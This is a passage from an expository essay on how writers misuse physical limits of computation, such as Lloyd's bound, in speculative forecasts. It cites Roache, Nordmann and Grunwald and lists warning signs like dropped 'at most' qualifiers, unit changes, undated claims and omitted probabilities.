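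Roache is right that low probability alone is no reason to ignore a possibility. But her argument requires someone to estimate the probability and keep it in the calculation, and the writers Nordmann criticised drop it partway through their arguments. A 2% chance of a hundredfold gain in efficiency may well deserve study, but the study's conclusions should still treat it as a 2% chance. Grunwald later took a position between Roache's and Nordmann's, accepting speculation about future technology as long as its authors make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He calls such work exploratory philosophy and thinks it should not be presented as applied ethics.

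### Warning signs in a text

Most misuses of computing limits have at least one of four faults. This invented example has all four: "A kilogram of matter can perform 5 × 10^50 operations per second and a brain needs 10^15, so a future laptop will run 5 × 10^35 minds."

The most serious omission is the phrase "at most". The first clause gives an upper limit, and we can't infer anything about a laptop from it, but without "at most" it reads like the specification of a machine. Writers tend to drop the phrase when they cite a summary of Lloyd's paper instead of the paper.

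The unit also changes partway through, from Lloyd's operations to floating-point operations. Other common substitutions are erasures for operations, 4-bit arithmetic for 16-bit, and energy for power. A reader can catch most of these changes by writing the unit next to every number.

The phrase "a future laptop" gives no date, so no observation can count against the claim. With a date, a reader could compare the claim with current hardware and growth rates. For example, going from 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second per kilogram in 2026 to 5 × 10^50 by 2100 would require speed to double every eight months for 74 years.

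A forecast that something "will" happen leaves out the probability. This omission is harder to notice in a long argument that uses "could" for each step and "will" only in the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on five steps and each has an even chance given the ones before it, the conclusion has about a 3% chance.

When the wording doesn't show whether a physical limit is being used as a ceiling or as a prediction, a reader can lower the limit by ten orders of magnitude and work through the argument again. A forecast for 2040 that uses the limit only as a ceiling stays the same. But if an estimate of how many minds a laptop could run falls by a factor of ten billion, the limit was used as a prediction.
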